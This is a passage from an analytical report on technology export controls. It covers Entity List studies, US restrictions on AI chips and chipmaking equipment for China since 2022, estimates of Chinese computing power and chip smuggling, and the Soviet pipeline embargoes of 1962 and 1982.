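| Study | Companies affected | Research spending | Patents | Size or profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albertson and colleagues | On the Entity List | Not studied | Not studied | Revenue down 58% |
| Hayakawa and Yang | On the Entity List and a stock exchange | No clear change | Not studied | Assets down about 6% |
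| Cao and colleagues | On the Entity List, with patents | Not studied | Down 9.9% | Not studied |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | On the Entity List and a stock exchange | Up | Up | No clear pattern |
| Han and colleagues | In restricted fields | Not reported | Less innovation | Profits down |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods controlled in 2007 | Up 49.1% | Up 41.3% | Sales down 3.4% |

Some of the disagreement comes from how economists measure research spending. Several earlier studies measured it as a share of assets and found that the share rose. Hayakawa and Yang point out that the share can rise without any extra research. If a company spends 10 on research and its assets fall from 100 to 94, the share rises from 10% to 10.6%.

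The choice of companies also matters. Cao and colleagues studied companies that went on the list between 2013 and 2019, using patent data that end in 2021. Liu, Ruan and Zheng had data up to 2023, so their companies had more time to recover. Those companies were also publicly traded, and the sample is small enough for a few successful companies to affect the result.

The 2007 rule was also much milder than the Entity List. It cut off particular products, and the affected companies' sales fell by only 3.4%, so they had a reason to do more research and the money to pay for it. A company on the Entity List, which needs a licence for nearly everything American, has an even stronger reason to find replacements, but it may have lost half the revenue that would have paid for them.

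Government money can make up for some of that. Hayakawa and Yang found that subsidies to restricted companies rose by about 23%, mostly for companies whose licence applications would normally be refused. Research spending might have fallen without this help. If so, the restrictions had a cost that the Chinese state paid, and it wouldn't appear in the companies' research budgets. The increase lasted only a year in their data, and such support would become expensive if hundreds more companies needed it.

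Even if research and patenting did rise, this wouldn't show that the controls sped up China's technological progress. A company that loses access to a foreign part may spend years developing and patenting its own version, and end up with something it could previously have bought. Han and colleagues call this "reinventing the wheel", and found that Chinese companies in fields more cut off from American technology filed more patents but were less profitable and less productive. Huawei's operating system and 2023 processor both took a great deal of new research to replace things the company had been able to get in 2019.

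The replacement may be valuable later, because a company that can make its own parts is harder to threaten and may eventually improve on the original. None of these studies can show whether these benefits outweigh the lost time, because none records when companies' products reached a given level of performance.

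## AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China since 2022

In October 2022 the US government began restricting exports of AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to all of China. Economists can study the Entity List by comparing listed companies with unlisted ones, but countrywide controls leave no unrestricted group of Chinese companies for comparison. The evidence therefore comes mostly from estimates of how many chips China makes, buys, rents and smuggles.

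### Four years of changing rules

The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. The October 2022 rules stopped it from selling its two best, the A100 and the H100, to China without a licence. They also restricted equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make them. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with links to other chips slow enough to comply with the rules.

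In October 2023 the Commerce Department restricted the H800 too, and blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever their data centres were. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

The Trump administration in effect banned the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision that July. In December 2025 it announced that it would also allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China, according to McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that the change in policy cut the performance gap between chips for controlled and uncontrolled countries from 23.6 times to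 3.54 times. They also find that Nvidia's chips double in speed every 1.43 years on a common type of AI calculation. Counting the doublings turns each gap into a lag:

log₂(23.6) × 1.43 ≈ 6.5 years

log₂(3.54) × 1.43 ≈ 2.6 years

Despite American approval, the Chinese government urged companies to use Chinese chips and held up about 600,000 H200s due to enter from Hong Kong, according to Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) in *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. Some of China's chip shortage therefore results from Beijing's own choices, which makes it harder to say how much the American controls caused.

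Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips legally in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note from an American law firm, explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply Chinese companies with a "significant" amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's speed. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million units with about 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is quite low:

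12 million ÷ (790 million ÷ 50,000) ≈ 760 H100s

Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. A Chinese company could presumably still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres. Those chips would help it answer users' questions but wouldn't be much use for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train their models at home and run them abroad, according to a summary by AIAIAI.FYI (2026).

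The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already supply Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. But Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from China.

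### Processors, memory and light

An AI model consists of billions of numbers, and running it means multiplying them. AI processors do many of these multiplications at once. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the best ones, and the foreign direct product rule lets the US government restrict what TSMC makes for Chinese customers. Most developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, so a competitor has to offer good software as well as a good chip.

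A fast processor sits idle if data doesn't arrive in time. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips, placing the stack beside the processor and connecting the two with thousands of tiny wires. When a model writes an answer, it has to reread its stored numbers for each new piece of text, so memory often limits its speed more than the processor does. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all HBM.

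The processor's own speed depends heavily on how many transistors fit on it, which in turn depends on lithography. The newest lithography machines print with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The previous generation uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres. A shorter wavelength prints finer lines. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China.

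Chinese factories can instead print very fine features with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. This takes longer and costs more, and more chips fail because each exposure has to line up with the last.

AI chips and chipmaking equipment are much closer to chokepoints than the equipment China bought around 2000, when a German or Swedish company could often supply what the United States refused to export. Japan and the Netherlands also restricted exports by their own equipment makers in 2023. China can still buy some of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, but Congress is considering a bill to stop those sales.

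### What Chinese factories can make

N+3, SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. In 2020, TSMC was already making chips for Huawei that were denser than SMIC's are now, so SMIC is about six years behind.

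Some of that lag predates the 2022 rules. SMIC began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC's equivalent. If the lag has since grown to six years, a rough guess is that losing access to EUV and other equipment has set SMIC back two years so far. The true figure could be lower, because each new generation is harder and SMIC might have slipped anyway, or higher, because SMIC had been catching up in earlier decades and might have continued.

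SMIC's lag behind TSMC will probably grow. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. TSMC aims to start production on a 1.6-nanometre process by 2028.

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI processors, which it sells under the name Ascend. Its best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates this year's production as follows, measured in H100 equivalents. The third row is the second divided by the first.

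| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined power, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average power per chip, in H100s | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is about a seventh as powerful on paper, so their total computing power is less than 4% of that of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's better software probably makes the real gap wider, but Huawei partly compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them into one system, 384 against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. The price gap is smaller than the performance gap. If Huawei's better version of the 950 sells for about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as an Nvidia chip at $40,000.

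High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main bottleneck. About half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that another 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The last figure may be too high, since no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume in November, according to Downing (2026) in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

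Huawei's statements support the view that production is the problem. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months, but admitted that it couldn't make enough to meet demand. Production is less of a problem for ordinary chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that SMIC's total capacity grew by about 10% in the year to September.

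### How much computing power Chinese developers have

Chinese developers have more computing power than Chinese factories could provide, because they also use imported, rented and smuggled chips. Estimates of their share differ mostly because they count different things.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which counts purchases by customers in mainland China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which goes by location instead, reports that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips it makes itself, and 72% in the United States.

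The broadest estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 2.8 million H100s (likely range 1.8 to 4.8 million), about 14% of the world's roughly 20 million at the time. A second analyst published by ChinaTalk started from how much computing Chinese companies seemed to need and reached almost the same number. The two analysts didn't compare figures until they had finished, but the second admits to a lot of guesswork, so the close match may be luck.

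Two other estimates imply a similar total. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese companies would have access to about one million H100s' worth of computing abroad by the end of 2026. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that roughly 30% of Chinese companies' computing is overseas. If both are right, the total would be about 3.3 million H100s' worth.

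These totals are a poor guide to the size of the largest data centres. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Chips are more useful for training a leading model when they are concentrated in a few very large data centres than when the same number are spread around the country.

### Why the models are only months behind

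On public tests, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. A more exact figure would be misleading, because the gap varies by test and the leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. It is clearer that the gap was narrowing until recently. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) describes Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as "creeping ever closer" to their American rivals.

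It may seem odd that a country six years behind in chipmaking can be months behind in AI. But a developer with worse chips can use more of them, and the amount of computing that goes into leading models grows so fast that even a large shortfall doesn't amount to many years. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that it doubles every 6 to 10 months. Suppose a Chinese developer can afford only a quarter as much computing as its American competitor, which means it is two doublings behind:

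2 doublings × 6 to 10 months = 12 to 20 months

That would be the lag if both developers used the same methods. If the Chinese developer has a method that needs half as much computing, the lag shrinks by one doubling, or 6 to 10 months. This benefit may be temporary, because American developers can adopt any method that Chinese developers publish. Any American advantage from methods that leak out is also temporary.

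DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company building strong models with limited computing power. It trained V3 and R1 on H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the first set of rules (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). Its success partly reflects the year in which Nvidia could still sell China chips nearly as good as its best, although it is often taken as proof that the controls don't work.

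Chinese companies also benefited from legally renting Nvidia chips located abroad. Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice in the summer of 2026, and by August American officials were reviewing it, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. This requires only a large number of answers and enough chips to train on them. The Soviet Union, by contrast, needed most of a decade to copy the IBM 360 because its engineers had to build the hardware themselves. Distillation can shorten the lag considerably, though developers who rely on it can't easily get ahead of the model they copy.

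Test scores may also understate the damage, because a company can put its scarce chips into one good model and then lack the computing power to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and free models probably explain much of that difference, but a chip shortage may also contribute.

### Smuggling and Jensen Huang's testimony

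Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the bottom of the range is fairly solid, but anything above it depends on how much smuggling went undetected. For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips, with a similarly wide range.

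Trade statistics offer a way to check for smuggling that doesn't depend on catching smugglers. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. Nanos and colleagues found a much larger mismatch with Taiwan, where China's figure is 75 times Taiwan's. They call such statistics "infallible", which is far too strong, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it shipped the server. A legal server that stopped in Malaysia on its way to China would therefore also create a mismatch. Their better evidence is that servers reaching China by way of Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs.

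They also say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly a million H100s, which is well within Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data to subscribers, and outsiders can't easily check it.

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that the servers were too heavy to move unnoticed, Quartz reported. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers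 had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

The admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because it went against Nvidia's interests, but it doesn't help measure how much. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under suspicion, and got no clear answer (McGuire 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). In a written statement, Huang (2026) said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

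Megaspeed shows how a buyer can satisfy the rules on paper. According to McGuire, its ownership moved to a new Singapore company in November 2023, three weeks after Washington blocked sales to Chinese-owned companies everywhere. It had no customers and only $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought chips without needing a licence. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies that had bought Nvidia's chips kept supplying it. In the written statement, Huang denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and investigators have not established whether it did.

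The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much smuggling helped Chinese developers. If a third of China's computing power was smuggled, losing it would have set them back another 0.6 doublings, or about four to six months. This assumes that every developer would have lost the same share, but smuggled chips may have gone to companies that weren't training leading models.

### What Chinese companies said in November 2026

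The strongest evidence that the controls cause delay comes from the companies that need the chips. Two days after Washington announced the rule on renting, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company might need longer to develop a future generation of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," Lau said. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might reduce its long-term target for building data centres.

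These statements are more believable than most because telling investors about a shortage can lower a company's share price, though executives may also want an excuse for a late product. But the statements are predictions made within days of the rule, and nobody has yet observed a model that was delayed because of it.

Other reports also suggest that the controls have hurt China's AI industry. According to Kok and colleagues, a market strategist said SMIC was running at 98% of its capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Even in the Global Times, which has reason to play down the damage, the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang said the gap between the top Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time".

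Chinese companies rent roughly 30% of their computing power abroad. Losing all of it and replacing none would set them back by about half a doubling of computing power, or three to five months. Start-ups such as Moonshot would be hurt more than Tencent and Alibaba, which have their own data centres in China, because the start-ups would have to rent from larger competitors.

### How Chinese developers have adapted

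Chinese processors are now good enough for much of the work of running models, as opposed to training them. An analyst quoted in the Global Times says chips from Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon can handle many of the tasks for which companies had planned to buy the H200. Software is available to run DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei systems. Such claims in state media deserve some caution, but they are consistent with Huawei selling every chip it can make.

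Chinese developers have also released many strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This suits a company that is short of chips, because its users supply their own computers. To look for a link with American policy, Jin and colleagues counted "forks", the copies that programmers make of a software project to modify it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. After the 2022 rules, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power.

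The controls may have encouraged this, but they can't be the only cause. The Chinese government was already promoting open-source software before 2022, and free models help a newcomer win users abroad. The count of forks would also rise if an exciting Chinese model happened to come out around the same time as a new rule.

### Do the controls bind harder over time or build up Huawei?

Supporters of the controls argue that they will matter more as AI needs more computing. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* notes that OpenAI used about 25,000 processors to train GPT-4, and that by 2030 a leading model might need millions. A country can smuggle or stockpile 25,000 chips, but millions are much harder to hide. Huawei can't make up the difference soon. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, its output would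 be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Selling better chips to China would remove much of this advantage. The Institute for Progress studied the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip that the company wanted to sell there. It estimated that Chinese developers could have built computers as powerful as the best American ones for about 20% more. Because factories can't make enough AI chips to meet demand, some of the chips sold to China would otherwise have gone to American buyers.

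The best argument against the controls is that they give Chinese suppliers a protected market. Companies that would have preferred Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gains money for research and thousands of engineers who find faults in its software. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a projection by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market will fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, while Huawei's reaches about half. The figures are uncertain, since Hutong's analyst put Nvidia's share at 55% in 2025, but there is little doubt that it is now falling. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies is working towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028.

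For the next few years, supporters of the controls have the better case. Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, so extra demand won't produce more chips until China can make more HBM and better processors. Lifting the chip controls might not open the market to Nvidia either, because Beijing held up the H200s that Washington had approved. The argument that controls help Chinese firms by shielding them from foreign competition is stronger for chipmaking equipment. Chinese factories used to have little reason to try an unproven Chinese machine when they could buy a better foreign one, but now they often have no choice. If those machines become good enough in the 2030s, the controls will have helped create the competitors they were supposed to hold back.

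### What the controls cost American and allied companies

The H20 ban left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for chips it had designed for China and couldn't easily sell elsewhere. The longer-term cost to Nvidia is probably smaller than its lost share of the Chinese market suggests, because it can sell most of what it makes to other buyers while AI chips are scarce. That will change if supply catches up with demand.

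Companies in other countries may have less choice. Some manufacturers that build servers around Nvidia's chips have stopped supplying South-East Asian buyers, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. Nanos and colleagues write that some South-East Asian data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to resell their chips. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Samsung and SK Hynix can't sell HBM to China. ASML would lose more of its Chinese business under the MATCH Act, a bill that would ban exports of all its DUV immersion machines to China. McGuire expects Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year.

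## Why some controls delayed their targets and others did not

The table sets out the ten cases, with the longest delay that the evidence in each will bear.

| Case | What suppliers withheld | Target's main way round | Delay that can be shown | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computers and chips, 1949–91 | The best computers, chipmaking equipment | Copying IBM, spies, front companies | Some for advanced military users, in no known number of years | Weak on size |
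| East German chips, 1970–89 | The same goods | Stasi theft, secret purchases | None separable from the planned economy | Good on theft, weak on the embargo |
| Machine tools for the Soviet Union, 1972–87 | Bearing grinders, propeller mills | Licensed and illegal purchases, Soviet copies | Unknown | Weak |
| Supercomputers for India (1980s) and China (2015) | Complete machines, then Intel processors | Linking many ordinary chips, Chinese processors | About 5 years for some Indian engineers, 2–3 for one Chinese computer | Fairly good |
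| Rocket engines for India, satellites for China, 1992–2014 | Engine know-how, American satellites | Copying Russian engines, state launches | 5–10 years for India's engine, none shown for China | Fairly good for India |
| Chinese chipmaking, 1986–2008 | The newest American equipment | European and Japanese suppliers | At most 2–5 years in 2001, probably much less | Moderate |
| Company takeovers, 1987–2018 | Ownership of technology companies | Hiring staff, buying other companies | 1–3 years in flash memory, perhaps 5 in DRAM | Weak |
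| Investment in China, from 1996 | Taiwanese chip plants, American capital | Offshore companies, state money | None shown for Chinese companies | Weak |
| Restricted Chinese companies, 2007–26 | American goods and technology | Own research, local suppliers, subsidies | Six years for Huawei's revenue, none measured in technology | Good on revenue only |
| AI chips and equipment, since 2022 | AI chips, fast memory, lithography machines | Smuggling, renting, efficient methods | About 2 years in chipmaking, months in AI models | Moderate |

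Ten cases are too few for statistical analysis, and many of the possible causes occur together. For example, a country with a large home market often has many good engineers too. But a single counterexample is enough to show that an explanation is incomplete.

### Suppliers and substitutes

The number of willing suppliers is the explanation that best fits the cases. China lost little time when only the United States refused to sell it chipmaking machines, since it bought them from Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. The delay was longer or is still growing where nobody would sell China what it wanted, as with a DRAM company and extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines.

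A control's success depends on what else could do the same job, as well as on who else sells the item. India couldn't freely buy a complete supercomputer from anyone, but it built one in three years from British chips that were on open sale. Officials had counted the suppliers of complete machines, but the suppliers of parts mattered more. Soviet bearing factories could make up for worse grinders by discarding more of the bearings they made.

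### The pipe embargo of 1962

Two embargoes on pipeline equipment help show how much allied cooperation adds to an embargo's effect. NATO reluctantly agreed to the 1962 embargo, but the European allies openly defied the 1982 one.

In December 1959 the Soviet Union, Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary agreed to build the Druzhba ("Friendship") oil pipeline, which would be the longest in the world. The Soviet Union wanted 2.5 million tons of pipe for its whole network and sought 40% of it abroad, mostly in West Germany and Italy, according to Time's *The Allies*. In 1961 the American delegation at NATO proposed a ban on selling large-diameter pipe. *Whatʼs in a pipe?* describes strong British opposition, lukewarm support elsewhere and a long argument over whether steel pipe was a strategic good.

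The American case was partly military. In *Memorandum by the Ambassador at Large*, Thompson argued that transport was probably the weakest part of the Soviet military system, and that a pipeline to Central Europe would free railway wagons for other traffic. He accepted that the Soviet Union could make the pipe itself, but thought that switching factories to pipe would disrupt the economic plan and slow other industries for a while.

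West Germany, which had the most to lose, cancelled a $20 million order. Time reported that rebels in its parliament had enough votes to reverse the decision. The governing Christian Democrats then walked out, leaving the chamber five members short of a quorum, and the embargo survived, according to The Spectator (1963). The magazine predicted that the Soviet Union would finish the pipeline anyway with British, Italian and Japanese pipe. In May a British MP complained in parliament that West Germany was stopping Britain from selling pipe that the Soviet Union would start making itself if it could not buy it, according to Hansard (1963).

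Soviet factories started to make more pipe at least 1,020 mm across. Its share of the country's large-diameter welded pipe rose from about 9% in 1960 to 51% in 1965, according to *Soviet Energy Technologies*. Some of that increase would presumably have happened without the embargo, because the planners wanted the pipelines.

The Druzhba oil pipeline was due to open in 1963, but builders did not finish it until September 1964. *The Druzhba or "Friendship Pipeline"*, a NATO paper that the French delegation wrote about a decade later, attributes the delay to the embargo. The embargo probably delayed the pipeline by about a year at most, since big Soviet projects often ran late and part of the line had been carrying oil since February 1962.

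The embargo also didn't make the Soviet Union good at making pipe. Imports supplied about 58% of the widest pipe laid between 1961 and 1975, although that figure is probably somewhat too high. The newest gas pipelines, which ran at higher pressure, seem to have used almost only imported pipe.

### The gas turbine embargo of 1982

The next big quarrel was over a 4,650 km pipeline to carry gas from Siberia to Western Europe. The Soviet Union ordered 120 gas turbines from Italian, West German and British companies to drive the compressors that push the gas along. Every turbine needed a rotor, its spinning core, from the American company General Electric.

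On 30 December 1981, after the Polish government declared martial law, President Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. General Electric could no longer ship its rotors, but the French company Alsthom-Atlantique had a licence to make them. In June 1982, Reagan tried to close this gap by extending the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American licences (Hardt and Gold, *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, 1982).

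The European governments refused to comply. France ordered its companies to honour their contracts, Britain used a law to do the same, and West Germany said it couldn't stop deliveries. Even Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The US government punished the companies by cutting them off from American oil and gas equipment. The embargo ended later that year.

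The Reagan administration expected its export controls to delay the Soviet gas pipeline by up to two years. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) put the likely delay at about one year. Europe already had 20 of the American rotors and Alsthom could make 40 more, which together were enough for half of the turbines. The CIA also thought that, with some of its compressors missing, the pipeline could still carry about 85% of its planned volume, more than Western Europe had agreed to buy.

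Even one year may be too high an estimate of the delay. The CIA's *Comments on Scope of Sanctions Involving Oil and Gas Equipment Exports* forecast that the compressors would arrive one to two years late, but that the harsh climate would hold up construction by just as long. In that case the embargo would have added no delay. In February, the US intelligence officer responsible for economics was already complaining in *Some Perspectives on the Pipeline* (Ernst, 1982) that people who insisted on precise estimates didn't appreciate how many options the Soviet Union had.

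The Soviet Union announced that Siberian gas had started to reach France on schedule, on 1 January 1984. Time's *East-West* reported that Western specialists suspected it was coming through older pipelines, because builders had finished only one or two of the 41 compressor stations. Whatever the reason for the new pipeline's delay, it did not delay the gas sales that Washington had wanted to stop.

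The embargo also pushed the Soviet Union to build more of its own turbines. In the 1970s it had imported nearly 300 and made little progress on large models of its own, partly because its gas ministry preferred imports. The CIA's *USSR* (1984) estimates that yearly Soviet production of pipeline turbines rose from about 1,000 megawatts in 1981 to 2,100 in 1983. The embargo was not solely responsible, since engineers had already tested prototypes of the larger models. The rush disrupted other industries. Factories delayed turbines meant for power stations and chemical plants, and suppliers to the nuclear power programme, which was already behind schedule, had to make turbine parts.

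For all that, the Soviet Union still preferred Western turbines. It kept its order for 120 and bought another 21 from Italy.

### Did the CIA blow up a pipeline?

A well-known story credits the CIA with doing more damage than the embargo did. Thomas Reed, who had worked on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, wrote in a 2004 memoir that the agency let Soviet spies steal sabotaged control software. In Reed's account, the software raised the pressure in a Siberian pipeline until it exploded in the summer of 1982, in a blast visible from space.

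Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the regional KGB office at the time, gave a different account in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He remembered one explosion, in April, and blamed builders who hadn't weighted the pipe in marshy ground. Workers repaired it in a day. A KGB officer had good reason to deny that his service had been tricked, but nobody has produced documents to support Reed either. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) found no primary source or US government record of the explosion. The export pipeline wasn't carrying gas in 1982, so neither account would explain a delay to it.

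### What allied support can and can't do

Perović (2021), in *Energy Flow and Embargoes*, concludes that the Western energy embargoes served little purpose because Western Europe wanted the trade much more than the United States did. I agree that the embargoes achieved little, but I doubt that allied disagreement was the main reason. West Germany complied in 1962 and refused in 1982, yet the delay was about a year at most both times. Soviet industry could already make pipe and turbines, though not very well. A united alliance would have made the Soviet pipelines worse and more expensive, and perhaps delayed them a little longer. Cooperation among suppliers seems to matter most for goods that the target can't make at all.

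### Parts, speed, skill and customers

A buyer who needs parts and repairs stays dependent on the seller after the sale. In 1982 this worried Soviet officials, who repeatedly asked for deliveries of turbine parts to resume. The CIA thought that some maintenance had slipped but found no evidence that any pipeline had run short of parts. The embargo may have been too brief to cause a shortage. None of the ten cases is a clear test of whether withholding parts and repairs delays a buyer. American officials are now counting on this dependence, and have negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to keep Japanese and Dutch companies' staff from servicing machines in Chinese chip factories.

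The speed of the frontier affects what a delay costs more than how long it lasts. Nvidia's AI chips double in speed about every 1.43 years, so a five-year delay leaves the target with chips about one-eleventh as fast:

2^(5 ÷ 1.43) ≈ 11

India's rocket engine may also have been five to ten years late, but rocket engines improve slowly, so it was still useful when it flew. Rapid technological progress also creates problems for the side that imposes the control. Officials had to keep raising the speed above which supercomputer exports were restricted, and the switch to stacked flash memory gave YMTC a chance to enter the market while the leading firms were learning the new technology too.

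Absorptive capacity can increase the harm a control does but shorten its duration, which may be why people draw such different lessons from it. Skilled engineers get more out of each machine or document, so they lose more when they are denied it. Glitz and Meyersson found that stolen information helped East Germany most in the industries closest to the Western level. But skilled engineers also find substitutes faster. This would explain why CoCom's embargo mattered more in Soviet weapons laboratories than in ordinary offices. China probably loses more than the Soviet Union did from each item it can't get, but for a shorter time, unless the item is a true chokepoint.

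A large home market helps pay for substitutes. East Germany had few customers over whom to spread the high cost of its chips. China's memory makers lost money for years but then had millions of customers to sell to. Chinese equipment makers had plenty of chip factories nearby but couldn't win many of them as customers until the United States and its allies stopped selling them equipment. India developed its rocket engine with hardly any market because the government kept paying.

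### Do controls weaken with age?

The political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno expect the present controls on China to lose effectiveness, as CoCom's did. They argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that control lists widen, some goods evade enforcement, allies quarrel, and China is much better than the Soviet Union was at using what gets through.

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, promised a "small yard" and a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow range of technology. Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons why the range grows. Civilian and military technology overlap, particularly in China, where the government deliberately mixes them, so there is always another product with some military use. Governments also use controls to punish unrelated behaviour, as Washington did after Poland declared martial law and again after a Chinese spy balloon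 crossed the United States in 2023. Finally, politicians gain support by calling the other party soft. One former Biden official described to Lind and Mastanduno a daily struggle against the Defense Department and other agencies that wanted to control more technology.

The October 2023 rules extended licence requirements to 43 more countries, and the December 2024 rules added 24 types of chipmaking equipment. A longer list means more licences to check and more foreign companies with a reason to cheat.

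Control lists have widened in the last few years, but they don't always. CoCom's list shrank by more than half between 1952 and 1958, and American officials kept relaxing the speed limit for exported computers in the 1990s. Governments seem to widen their lists when they are frightened and shorten them when they feel less threatened or want something. The Trump administration tightened its rules on AI chips in 2025 and loosened them within a few months, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on minerals.

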